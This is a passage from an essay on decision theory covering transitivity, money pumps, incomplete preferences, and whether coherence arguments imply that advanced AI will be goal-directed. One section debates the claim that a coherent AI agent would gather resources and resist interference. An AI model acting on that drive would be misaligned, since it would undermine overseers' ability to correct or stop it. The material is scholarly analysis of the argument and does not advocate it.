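| The mountains, turning down home | Home, turning down the mountains |

If outcomes always include the rejected option, no outcome appears in two different pairs, so no set of choices between pairs can violate transitivity. This would be true even if Maurice had chosen at random. He could violate transitivity only through further preferences, such as one between "home, turning down Rome" and "home, turning down the mountains", but nobody can offer him that choice.

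Broome answers in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If turning down the mountains makes staying at home cowardly, and Maurice can reasonably care about that, then staying at home is two outcomes, while Rome and the mountains are still one each. His ranking then has no circle. From best to worst, it is home after turning down Rome, Rome, the mountains, and home after turning down the mountains. If fear of seeming cowardly is no reason to prefer one way of staying at home to the other, the two are the same outcome and Maurice's preferences are irrational. The guest passes Broome's test more easily, because manners plainly give her a reason to distinguish the two apples.

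Broome's answer gives transitivity some force again, but it needs a further rule about which differences people may care about. The axioms don't include such a rule, and decision theory is supposed to let people want whatever they like as long as their preferences are consistent. Someone who rejects the rule can insist that every difference matters to him, and then none of his choices between two options will violate transitivity.

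The philosopher James Dreier thinks it is misleading to read decision theory as an instruction to maximise expected utility. Someone whose preferences violate the axioms has no utility function to maximise, and someone whose preferences satisfy them is already maximising one. The remaining advice is to "Attend to the Axioms!", which means checking that one's preferences are consistent with one another. Dreier recognises that describing outcomes finely creates a deeper problem than the ones it solves. Preferences can fail the check only if something has already settled which outcomes are the same, and on Dreier's reading utility is not an independent quantity that could settle this.

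### Generalised expected utility

*Great Expectations. Part I* (Chu and Halpern, 2003) changes the expected utility formula, whereas the repairs so far keep it and change the outcomes. The paper replaces probabilities with "plausibilities", which need not be numbers, and lets utilities be any values, such as "terrible" and "terrific". It also replaces multiplication and addition with two new operations. The generalised expected utility of an act is the "sum", over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's plausibility "times" its utility.

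They prove that every preference relation on acts has a representation of this kind, even if it is incomplete or circular. The proof makes each part of the formula stand for itself. Suppose an umbrella keeps a walker dry in the rain and encumbers her in fine weather. The plausibility of rain is just the event "rain", and the utility of being dry is just the outcome "dry". Their product is the pair (rain, dry). The other product is (fine, encumbered). Adding means putting the pairs together, so the umbrella's generalised expected utility is

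{(rain, dry), (fine, encumbered)},

which is a complete description of taking the umbrella. Every act is therefore its own expected utility. The last step is to rank these values exactly as the agent ranks the acts. If the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the values go round in the same circle, since nothing in the definition requires their order to be transitive.

As with Shah's construction, the representation contains nothing that wasn't already in the preferences. Chu and Halpern regard this as an advantage, because they want a framework for comparing decision rules rather than another rule. Suppose an agent is unsure which of two probability distributions is correct. One act has an expected utility of 10 under the first and 2 under the second, while another act has 4 under both. If the agent prefers an act only when its expected utility is higher under both distributions, the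 agent has no preference here. If the agent compares worst-case expected utilities, it prefers the second act. Both rules use the same pairs of numbers, (10, 2) and (4, 4), and differ only in how they order them.

Conditions on the operations and the ordering restore specific restrictions on preferences. Chu and Halpern match six of Savage's postulates with such conditions, one by one. Transitivity of preferences requires a transitive order on the values of the acts. The sure-thing principle requires that replacing a part that two sums have in common never changes which sum is larger. A designer can then adopt some of the postulates without the others, which may suit software that acts for a user with incomplete preferences.

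Even this theorem depends on how one describes outcomes. Suppose Alice has a red umbrella and a blue one, and the only outcomes are "getting wet" and "staying dry". Both umbrellas lead to the same outcome whatever the weather, so they must have the same generalised expected utility. If Alice prefers the red one, no choice of plausibilities, utilities or operations can represent this preference unless the outcomes also include the umbrella's colour.

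### What the construction implies about agents

Shah criticised an argument about advanced AI. Its premise is that a highly intelligent agent won't make choices that waste what it values. Such an agent will satisfy the axioms, so other people can describe it as maximising expected utility. The argument's conclusion is that the agent will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, and so will tend to gather resources and resist interference, because both help with almost any goal.

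The last step doesn't follow. The twitching robot also maximises expected utility for some function, and so does a robot that always takes the option labelled "A", but neither gathers resources. It is also hard to say how a trader could exploit them, because they don't seem to have preferences that a trade could frustrate. Shah agrees that nobody would want to build such machines, and he expects people to build goal-directed ones. He argues that this expectation depends on facts about people and machines and doesn't follow from the theorem.

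Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose arguments Shah was criticising, replies that Shah misunderstands how the argument works. Consider an agent that pays a penny for each swap in a circle from apples to cherries to bananas and back to apples. It could have a utility function over histories that values the circle for its own sake. But if training scores an AI on later outcomes, strategies that go in circles will score poorly, and training will tend to remove them. Yudkowsky thinks natural selection has had the same effect on animals, which mostly behave as if they had ranked desires.

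Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, separates this into two claims. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the argument has to explain why it would. The second is that a sufficiently competent agent that cares about outcomes will gather resources and resist interference. Shah's examples count against asserting the second claim without the first. A very competent agent might want only to act at random without planning ahead, and it could do so perfectly without gathering any resources.

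Yudkowsky's reply gives a reason for the first claim. Byrnes accepts this reason as legitimate, since developers already train AI systems with rewards for getting checkable results. But this reason is a prediction about what developers will do and what training will produce, so it doesn't follow from the axioms. It also doesn't settle whether an agent made effective by training will care about anything besides outcomes. Another commenter objects that "coherence arguments", the usual name for arguments that inconsistent agents lose things they value, has always covered reasoning about selection too. That disagreement is about a label and doesn't affect whether the first claim needs its own evidence.

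Byrnes illustrates the gap with a class of teenagers running a pretend stock market. None of them cares about finishing with a lot of pretend money, but they all enjoy making prices match their favourite funny numbers. Anyone who wanted the pretend money could easily make a profit, but nobody does. A commenter replies that players who trade as a joke will soon run out of money, so those who trade consistently will dominate the market. That is probably right if some players want money and the joking players can't get any more. But going bankrupt only removes the joking players' influence over prices. It doesn't change what they want, and it happens only because someone else in the market cared about money to begin with.

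### Pressure from inside

Grace agrees that the axioms rule out no behaviour, but argues that they can still make some behaviour more likely. An observer may find a utility function that fits what an agent does even when the agent's real preferences conflict. She compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit and talk, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second is much more likely to move once the couple settles the argument.

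Her example of an agent with this kind of conflict is a software assistant that arranges a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then $7 a week for a version with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for a membership that excludes the classes it agreed to pay extra for. An observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence, or that it just likes agreeing to things. But if the assistant really wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two inconsistently from one offer to the next, then it has a reason to change, and its makers have a reason to change it. Competition may also favour assistants that don't waste money.

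Grace expects such changes to be small. If an agent will trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting one exact sequence of trades, or something unrelated to the balls. Agents that resolve conflicts among their preferences will therefore tend to become better at pursuing what they already wanted. But if an agent firmly values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days, it has no conflict to resolve and no reason to change.

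The strength of this pressure is unclear. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also by Grace, lists the conditions for an agent to change itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences, and the likely loss must be large enough to be worth preventing. It must also respond to the loss by becoming consistent, when it might instead conclude that the loss was fine because each trade was good. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent, and many still make Allais's choices.

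Grace and Shah found in the discussion of her essay that they mostly agreed. She distinguishes agents that weakly have goals, because they sometimes take outcomes into account, from agents that strongly have goals and pursue outcomes consistently. The pressure she describes can turn weak goals into strong ones, but it doesn't explain why an intelligent system must have goals even weakly, which is the step Shah questioned.

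Ngo objects instead that Grace's argument depends on an account of what a preference is inside an agent, separate from its behaviour, and he thinks nobody has a satisfactory one. He compares expected utility with health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points in some class of games, and real people also die if they suffer too much damage, but the theorems wouldn't show what health is. Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, replied that a proof that doctors should use such points to decide whom to treat first would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it might help with that decision, but he wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by maximising its health points. His objection doesn't refute Grace's examples, since the couple in the second car plainly do disagree. It applies when those examples are extended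 to a machine whose internal workings nobody can yet describe in terms of preferences.

### When the description is worth using

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez responds to Shah by proposing that a system is goal-directed if treating it as an expected utility maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. A chess program passes this test because asking which move would help it win is much quicker than working through its code by hand. The twitching robot fails because, although a program could predict it by modelling the whole world and picking the twitch with the highest utility, a program that just prints "twitch" would be shorter and equally accurate.

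"Efficient" can refer to the effort a particular observer needs, or to the length of the shortest program that predicts the system. Shah objects to the first version because many people find it easiest to think of their laptops as wanting things, yet they needn't fear that laptops will take over the world. The second version can avoid this objection, since it doesn't depend on what the owner knows about computers. A mouse may still pass either test, so passing isn't enough to make a system dangerous. Another commenter notes that the test is hard to use in advance. To find the best way to predict a proposed AI system, one may have to work out how it will behave, which would already answer the question the test was meant to help with.

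In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) suggests that competition may select for agents that others can model as maximisers, even if nobody designed them that way. But, as with the bets on rain, the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. An observer who knows an agent's goal can infer its beliefs from its choices. Suppose a doctor wants to cure as many patients as possible. If she thinks that one treatment cures 90 per cent of patients who have a certain gene and 30 per cent of the rest, and that another cures 50 per cent of everyone, she should switch to the first when the chance that a patient has the gene passes one third, because 0.3 + 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.5. If she switches only at one half, an observer who is sure of her goal can infer that her estimates are different.

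When an agent's goal is unknown, testing it in changed surroundings can narrow the possibilities. If someone connects a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it keeps the air conditioner running as the room gets colder. An agent that cared about the temperature and understood the new wiring would turn it off. The test works because it treats "a warm room" as the same outcome under both arrangements. If the utility function could assign a separate value to every combination of wiring and temperature, the thermostat's behaviour would also count as maximising utility.

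### How much an outcome may include

Ngo's main example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. She ends up where she began, with $150 less. Whether this shows that her preferences are circular depends on what she may care about.

Suppose a woman pays for a trip that ends in the city where she started. If an outcome is a snapshot of the world at one time, and the snapshot records only her city and her money, the trip counts as a failure to maximise utility, since she could have stayed put for free. But many sensible goals aren't about snapshots. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. At the end of that time there may be no record of who read it when, so you couldn't tell from a snapshot whether she had succeeded. Similarly, a musician who wants to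 play a whole song doesn't get what he wants if he plays only the last note and falsely believes he has played the rest.

The accusation still fails if the snapshots are more detailed. The traveller comes back to San Francisco slightly older, perhaps sunburned, and with new memories, so she never returns to the state she left. People normally ignore such differences, but no axiom requires an agent to ignore them. Ngo later lost confidence in the exact definitions he used for this argument, but he still endorsed its general thrust.

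| What the outcome may include | Can the trip violate the axioms? | What the agent can't care about |
|---|---|---|
| Her city and her money | Yes | Anything else, including the journey |
| Every detail of the present | No, because she never returns to the same state | Past events that left no trace |
| The whole history | No, whatever route she takes | Nothing that happens |

The axioms rule out less behaviour when outcomes can include more. If an outcome includes only the city and the money, the trip violates the axioms, but so does a drive round the bay taken for pleasure. If it includes the whole history, the drive, the book and the song are all consistent with the axioms, and so is every twitch of the robot. An argument that the traveller should have stayed at home therefore needs a premise about what she cares about, in addition to the axioms.

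## What transitive preferences require

Once it is settled which outcomes an agent distinguishes, transitivity rules out many patterns of preference. Five outcomes make ten pairs, so an agent that is never indifferent could have any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of preference. Only 120 of these are transitive, one for each possible ranking of the five outcomes, so transitivity doesn't rule out any ranking, however strange.

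### From a ranking to numbers

A utility function can represent any complete and transitive ranking of outcomes if the outcomes are countable, meaning they fit into a list, even an endless one. Whole numbers and fractions are countable, but the points on a line are not.

To prove this, we can list the outcomes in any order and give them weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The utility of an outcome x is the sum of the weights of every outcome that x is at least as good as, including x itself. The weights add up to at most 1, so every outcome has a finite utility.

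- Suppose x is at least as good as y. By transitivity, x is also at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as. Every weight in y's sum is therefore in x's sum too, so u(x) is at least u(y).
- Suppose x is strictly better than y. Then x's sum also contains x's own weight, which y's sum lacks, so u(x) is greater than u(y).
- By completeness, every pair of outcomes falls under one of these cases, so the numbers match the whole ranking.

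For example, a woman prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries. If the fruits are listed as bananas, cherries, apples, their weights are ½, ¼ and ⅛. Cherries then get ¼, bananas get ½ + ¼ = ¾, and apples get ½ + ¼ + ⅛ = ⅞. Listing the fruits in a different order would change some of the numbers but not the ranking, and only the ranking is meaningful.

The proof does not depend on what the outcomes are or why the agent ranks them as it does. The outcomes could be sums of money, or the 1,024 possible histories of the cleaning robot. The proof assigns numbers to a ranking with a separate exception for every rainy Tuesday in the same way as it does to "more money is better". Transitivity therefore does not support the idea that a goal must be simple or unconditional.

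### When the outcomes don't fit into a list

Lexicographic preferences work like the order of words in a dictionary. Suppose a buyer ranks cars by safety and considers comfort only when two cars are exactly equally safe. Her ranking is complete and transitive, but if safety and comfort can each take any value from 0 to 1, no utility function represents it.

Suppose a utility function did represent these preferences. At each level of safety, the most comfortable car would have a higher utility than the least comfortable one, and some fraction would lie between those two utilities. These intervals can't overlap, because the least comfortable car at one level is preferred to the most comfortable car at any lower level. Every level of safety would therefore have its own fraction. This is impossible, because there are more levels of safety than fractions: the levels can't all be put in an infinite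 list, as the fractions can.

Larger sets therefore need a further condition. There must be a list of outcomes such that, whenever the agent strictly prefers x to y, something on the list is no better than x and no worse than y. The buyer's preferences fail this condition because the list would need an entry for every level of safety. If safety and comfort came only in whole points from 0 to 100, there would be 10,201 kinds of car, and 101 × safety + comfort would represent her ranking.

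This matters for expected utility because even two outcomes give a different lottery for every probability between 0 and 1, so the lotteries can't all be put in a list, even an infinite one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom supplies the extra condition needed to represent preferences over them with a utility function.

### Trading fruit in a circle

The most common argument that preferences should be transitive is the money pump. Suppose a woman prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. She has an apple. A trader offers her a cherry for the apple and a cent, then a banana for the cherry and a cent, then an apple for the banana and a cent. She accepts each offer because she prefers what she gets, and finishes with an apple and three cents less.

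This version works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. If she knows there will be exactly three offers, she can reason backwards. She would accept the third, so accepting the second means ending up with an apple and three cents less. She would rather stop at the cherry, having paid one cent, so she makes the first trade and refuses the second, which leaves her with something she prefers to her apple.

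Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives a stricter version that works against her even when she foresees everything. She again starts with an apple, and the series ends as soon as she accepts an offer.

| Offer | If she accepts | What she expects if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps the apple and pays a cent | A banana |
| 2 | Swaps the apple for a banana | A cherry |
| 3 | Swaps the apple for a cherry | The apple |

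At the third offer, she would take the cherry. At the second, she is therefore choosing between a banana and a cherry, so she would take the banana. At the first, she is choosing between a banana and an apple that costs a cent. She prefers the apple, so she pays a cent for an apple she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. If a small change in price never alters her preferences, a longer series of offers can make her pay more than a million dollars.

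The order of the offers also avoids a problem with reasoning backwards. In many games, a player has to predict what she would do after making a mistake, and it's unclear why she should still trust herself then. Here the recommended choice always ends the series, so she only has to trust herself for as long as she hasn't made a mistake.

Gustafsson is careful to list what the argument assumes:

- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
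- If someone prefers one thing to another, there is some small cost she would accept to get it.
- A rational agent takes its own later choices into account, at least where it has made no mistake so far.
- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
- The series of offers is possible.
- If some preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational everywhere, even if the situation never arises.

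Someone could reply that "an apple for a cent, when I could have had it for free" is a different outcome from "an apple for a cent", and that she likes it less. Gustafsson blocks this reply with a rule much like Broome's, so the argument depends on a view about which differences matter, as the case of Maurice did.

### Intransitive without a circle

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that people who cite money pumps often claim too much. He objects, among other things, that a money pump against cyclic preferences doesn't establish that preferences must be transitive. A woman who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries, but is indifferent between apples and cherries, has preferences that are neither transitive nor cyclic. She need not accept the third offer in the table.

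Gustafsson answers this case by supposing that the apple costs a cent. The agent presumably still prefers the apple to a banana, but the cent should break her indifference between apples and cherries, so that she prefers a cherry to the apple. Since she also prefers a banana to a cherry, her preferences now form a circle.

Gustafsson admits that the claim about the cent is itself a special case of transitivity, so he also offers an argument based on gambles. In it, the roll of a die decides which fruit she gets.

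| | Roll of 1 | Roll of 2 or 3 | Roll of 4, 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Apple | Banana | Cherry |
| Gamble 2 | Banana | Cherry | Apple |
| Gamble 3 | Cherry | Apple | Banana |

On a roll of 1, 2 or 3, she prefers gamble 1's prize to gamble 2's. On any other roll the two prizes are equally good, so she should prefer gamble 1. By the same reasoning, she should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1. The original money pump then works on the gambles.

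Neither argument covers a woman who can't rank apples against cherries at all. Gustafsson has to assume completeness to exclude her preferences, and Thornley's main objection applies to that assumption.

### Gaps in the ranking

In Thornley's example, someone chooses between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. She may have no preference between them, and still have none if the egg comes with an extra dollar. If she were indifferent between the egg and the album, she would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. Since she doesn't, she has what philosophers call a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

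Thornley checked the theorems that writers on AI usually cite for the claim that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility will lose things they value. Nothing in the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage or Bolker concerns losses. Dutch book arguments show that a bookmaker can exploit someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, but they don't constrain preferences. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. That leaves money pumps, which are arguments with disputable premises, not theorems. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so the case for these conditions depends heavily on whether there is also a money pump for completeness.

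The obvious attempt uses two swaps. The owner of the egg may exchange it for the album, since she doesn't prefer the egg. She may then pay a dollar to exchange the album for the egg, since she doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar. If she makes both swaps, she ends up with her original egg and one dollar less.

Thornley points out that nothing forces her to do both. She can follow the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Suppose she knows these four offers are coming.

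| Offer | Options already turned down | Does the rule allow it? | What she holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The album for the egg | None | Yes, and she accepts | Album |
| The egg for the album and $1 | Egg | No, because she prefers the egg to the egg minus $1 | Album |
| The egg for the album | Egg, egg minus $1 | Yes, and she accepts | Egg |
| The album for the egg and $1 | Album, egg minus $1 | No, because she prefers the album to the album minus $1 | Egg |

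She can drift back and forth between the egg and the album, but she never pays for the journey.

The rule never requires her to choose against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she foresees the offers. Suppose she turns down the egg and then faces a choice between two items, one of which is worse than the egg. Under the rule, she must take the other. If she preferred the forbidden item to the permitted one, then by transitivity both would be worse than the egg, and she would have foreseen that and kept the egg.

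This guarantee can fail when she faces a choice she didn't expect. If she gives up the egg and then unexpectedly has to choose between the egg minus $1 and the egg minus $2, the rule forbids both. Thornley replies that a loss due to ignorance needn't show a fault in anyone's preferences. In the discussion that followed, he also came to doubt whether someone predicting what AI systems will do may assume that the systems know all the offers in advance.

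### Do refused options still matter?

Gustafsson considers and rejects a similar escape in a book that appeared before Thornley's objection. Once the owner has swapped the egg for the album, she can no longer keep the egg, and by separability, having turned it down can't make the egg minus $1 a worse choice than it would otherwise be. Her mistake must have been the first swap, because she should not give up the egg when she might later choose something worse and couldn't end up with anything better.

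Gustafsson then builds a pump for owners who are cautious in this way. The series again ends when she accepts an offer.

| Offer | If she accepts | What she might get if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg minus $1 | Egg minus $2, or album |
| 2 | Egg minus $2 | Album |
| 3 | Album | Egg, or album minus $1 |
| 4 | Album minus $1 | Egg |

At offer 4 she has no preference, so she might do either. At offer 3, refusing could leave her with the album minus $1 and couldn't bring her anything she prefers to the album, so, being cautious, she accepts. At offer 2 she has no preference between the egg minus $2 and the album, so again she might do either. At offer 1, refusing could leave her with the egg minus $2 and couldn't bring her anything better than the egg minus $1, so she accepts and pays $1 to keep her egg, which she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

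An owner who follows Thornley's rule escapes this pump too. If she refuses the egg minus $1, she won't accept the egg minus $2. If she then refuses the album, she won't accept the album minus $1. She can see this in advance, so she has no reason to pay to restrict her later choices, and she ends up with the egg or the album without paying anything.

The dispute is therefore about separability, as it was when Machina and McClennen defended people who keep to a plan in the Allais game. Thornley's rule is easier to defend than their answer, because the Allais player who keeps to her plan has to gamble when she would now prefer the certain $3,000, whereas the owner of the egg only has to choose between things she doesn't rank. Gustafsson may be right that no principle of rationality forbids the owner from taking the egg minus $1, but she avoids the loss as long as she reliably doesn't take it.

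One of Thornley's critics in the online discussion also said that a trader could swap unranked goods in either direction, because the owner would have no preference against the swap. But someone with no preference can still refuse, and the rule tells her when. The critic then compared agents with gaps to a rock, which avoids exploitation by wanting nothing, and asked for an example of a powerful agent that had gaps and lost nothing. Thornley answered that one can describe a rock as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete, and that an agent of any ability could have gaps like the one between the egg and the album. Another commenter noted that gaps don't make agents turn down free money. Someone who can't rank an apple against a banana can still happily swap an apple for a banana and $10,000.

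A third challenge is harder to dismiss. Suppose a woman prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries, but has a gap between apples and cherries, so she might take either if offered both. Anyone who takes the cherry can later upgrade it to a banana for a penny, and the banana to an apple for another penny. She knows she would accept both upgrades, so taking the cherry would leave her with an apple and two pence poorer. She would therefore pay a penny to take the apple at the start, which means paying to avoid optional upgrades. Thornley agreed that this looks irrational, but the woman never ends up with something she likes less than another available option. Some readers will think that paying to have fewer options is enough to count against her preferences.

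Another commenter concluded that, to avoid losses, an agent needs either complete preferences or a combination of foresight, knowledge of the offers and a rule about its past refusals. Thornley accepted this. A capable agent could therefore still have incomplete preferences, but there is some reason to expect that agents with poor memories or frequent surprises would do better with complete ones.

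### Is it worth avoiding exploitation?

An agent with cyclic preferences might also have less drastic ways to protect itself than giving them up. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that the money pump argument fails if the agent's preferences over outcomes are themselves the standard of success. The argument's appeal comes from more basic desires, such as the desire to keep one's money. But to satisfy those desires, the woman with the fruit could act against her preferences at a crucial moment, or change them briefly, and keep her cyclic preferences the rest of the time. Thoma concludes that only people who want their dispositions to choose to stay stable over time and across situations have a reason to give up cyclic preferences.

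Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, weighs the advantages and disadvantages of consistent preferences for advanced AI systems, and finds the advantages smaller than they seem. Inconsistent preferences do no harm if nobody exploits them, and an exploiter would have to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods to trade. Someone determined to take advantage of an agent can also usually do it without a money pump. Consistent preferences don't protect an agent from fraudsters who lie, employers who use economic power, or investors who profit from knowing more than others do.

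Making preferences consistent has drawbacks. It takes effort that the agent could spend on something else, such as understanding the stock market. Satisfying the axioms exactly is computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in fine detail, though an approximation may be feasible. Transitivity can also be a disadvantage when an agent designs its own successor. Suppose the designer prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and gives the successor a transitive ranking with A above C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, even though the designer prefers C.

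Competition may not always remove cyclic preferences. Suppose a company board of three directors decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director can have transitive preferences, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Firms under heavy commercial pressure still use majority votes, presumably because the losses from such cycles are small or the votes have other advantages.

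Bales also notes that continuity has no true money pump. Someone who violates it may pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of something terrible, the same to avoid a 0.01 per cent risk, and so on for ever smaller risks. That may be strange, but she gets something for each penny. Bales is less sympathetic to Thornley on completeness. He suspects that a money pump does work against agents with incomplete preferences when the aim is to model how AI systems behave, though he doesn't argue the point in detail. He expects the threat of exploitation to push agents closer to expected utility maximisation, mostly in situations they often meet, but not all the way.

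### Fred's lunch

All this assumes that circular preferences are at least a fault, even if they aren't worth fixing. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, denies that. In his example, Fred can have pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. Fred hardly notices a $2 difference, but a $4 difference matters to him a lot. For each pair of dishes, Baumann adds Fred's gain or loss in taste to his gain or loss in money.

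| Comparison | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti instead of pizza | +0.300 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca instead of spaghetti | +0.300 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza instead of saltimbocca | −0.600 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Every total is positive, so Fred prefers spaghetti to pizza, saltimbocca to spaghetti, and pizza to saltimbocca. Baumann thinks these preferences are rational because they result from two ordinary features of human choice: Fred cares about more than one thing, and the value of a difference isn't proportional to its size. He still requires transitivity where only one thing matters, such as the taste of fruit, or where the value of every difference is proportional to its size.

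Fred's circular preferences require an unusual kind of nonlinear function, one that assigns value directly to price differences, so that losing $2 twice is not the same as losing $4. If each price had its own utility, on a curve of any shape, the money column would contain u($4) − u($2), u($6) − u($4) and u($2) − u($6), which always add up to zero, as the taste column does. Diminishing returns, thresholds and products like p³k²m can therefore never produce circular preferences, because they give each outcome its own utility. Baumann's money column adds up to 0.797 instead of zero.

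Baumann accepts this and defends it by arguing that no option has a value on its own and that people can only compare options, two at a time. On this view, objecting that Fred ought to give each meal a score assumes the transitivity in dispute. But even someone who compares only pairs faces a problem. Going from $2 to $6 is a loss of 0.002 for Fred in two steps and 0.799 in one, about 400 times as much. Baumann explains how Fred could come to make both judgements, but gives him no reason to trust both once he notices that they concern the same $4.

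Baumann objects to money pump arguments on the grounds that a rational person would stop trading on realising what was happening. That answers the simple pump but not Gustafsson's. Suppose Fred has ordered the saltimbocca, and the waiter offers him a chance to confirm the order for an extra cent, then to switch to spaghetti, then to switch to pizza. Fred foresees all the offers, works backwards and pays $6.01 for a meal he could have had for $6, assuming he minds the cent at all. Baumann also replies that Fred can't help having these preferences, so any irrationality the pump shows is blameless. This is a much weaker claim than that nothing is wrong with the preferences.

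His second example uses differences too small to taste. Someone gets a cent for each grain of sugar in her coffee. One more grain never changes the taste, so she always prefers the cup with one more grain and one more cent. But she would rather have one grain and a cent than 10,000 grains and $100, because coffee with that much sugar is disgusting. Gustafsson, writing about lumps of sugar, suggests a way to avoid this cycle. Two cups may taste the same while only one tastes different from a third. The drinker can then tell the two apart indirectly, which gives her a reason to rank them.

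### Do people's preferences go in circles?

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reported that under certain conditions people's choices are intransitive in consistent and predictable ways. He explained this by suggesting that people ignore small differences but not large ones. Suppose one gamble gives a 30 per cent chance of $5, a second a 35 per cent chance of $4.60, and a third a 40 per cent chance of $4.20. Someone who ignores differences of 5 percentage points and chooses the larger prize will choose the first over the second and the second over the third. But a difference of 10 points is too large to ignore, so she chooses the third over the first.

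In Tversky's main experiment, eight students, out of 18 who had volunteered, chose between five gambles. Each student saw all ten pairs 20 times, with other questions in between so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. They had to pick one gamble each time and couldn't say they had no preference. Students often answered the same question differently on different occasions, so Tversky counted them as preferring the gamble they chose more often in each pair. By this measure, some of the students had cyclic preferences.

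*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) shows that the measure can make transitive preferences look circular. In its example, a student meets his adviser every Monday, Wednesday and Friday and offers her a choice of two places each time. She always picks the one closer to where she has just taught, which is a different building on each of the three days. Her ranking is transitive every day. But over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. Counting majorities across days therefore produces a circle, as it does with Alice, Bob and Carol.

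The test they propose allows a person's ranking to vary as long as it is transitive on each occasion. A transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a circle, so over many occasions the percentages for the three steps can add up to at most 200. The adviser's are about 67 each, just within the limit. Another adviser in their example chooses the alumni centre over the library 90 per cent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 per cent of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 30 per cent of the time. His majority choices don't form a circle, but his total is 210, so no mixture of transitive rankings can explain his choices.

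Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to 107 datasets from groups of people, many of them from studies that had looked for intransitive choices. Twelve fell outside the limits, but only four did so by a statistically significant amount. That is under 4 per cent, about what a 5 per cent significance level would produce by chance. They also cite a 1985 reanalysis of Tversky's data by Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne, who kept his majority measure but corrected the statistics. Only one of the students' violations remained significant. A Bayesian analysis in 2005 favoured Tversky's conclusion, but the explanations it compared didn't include mixtures of transitive rankings.

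Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six of them and report that the early ones supported Tversky while later research cast doubt on his evidence. *Risky decision making* lists three more recent studies that failed to find his pattern.

These results are weaker evidence for transitivity than against Tversky's conclusion. Suppose someone has cyclic preferences but picks the wrong option a third of the time. She chooses in line with each preference in the cycle on about 67 per cent of occasions, like the adviser, so she passes the test. The test can detect cyclic preferences only in people who make fewer mistakes than that. It also can't separate transitivity from completeness in experiments like Tversky's, because a student whose preferences didn't rank two gambles still had to choose one.

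## Whether a utility maximiser must choose deterministically

Tversky's students often chose one gamble when they first saw a pair and the other when they saw the same pair again. An expected utility maximiser with fixed beliefs and tastes would do this only if the two gambles had equal expected utility. This is the basis of the third inference about such agents, that their behaviour must be quasi-deterministic. The inference is sound under certain conditions, but people can easily overlook these and expect too much from the conclusion.

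Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, begins with a driver approaching a stop sign at an empty crossroads. She would like to drive straight through, but there is a small chance that a police officer is watching. Could it ever make sense for her to decide by tossing a coin? Suppose the utility is 0 if she stops, 1 if she drives through unseen and −30 if she is fined. If the chance of an officer is 2 per cent, driving through has an expected utility of 0.98 − 0.6 = 0.38. Tossing a coin gives her half of that, 0.19, so she should drive through. If the chance is 5 per cent, driving through has an expected utility of 0.95 − 1.5 = −0.55 and tossing a coin has −0.275, so she should stop.

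The general proof is almost as short. Suppose an agent has options a₁ to aₙ and lets chance pick among them with probabilities r₁ to rₙ. The expected utility of this mixture is

r₁EU(a₁) + r₂EU(a₂) + … + rₙEU(aₙ),

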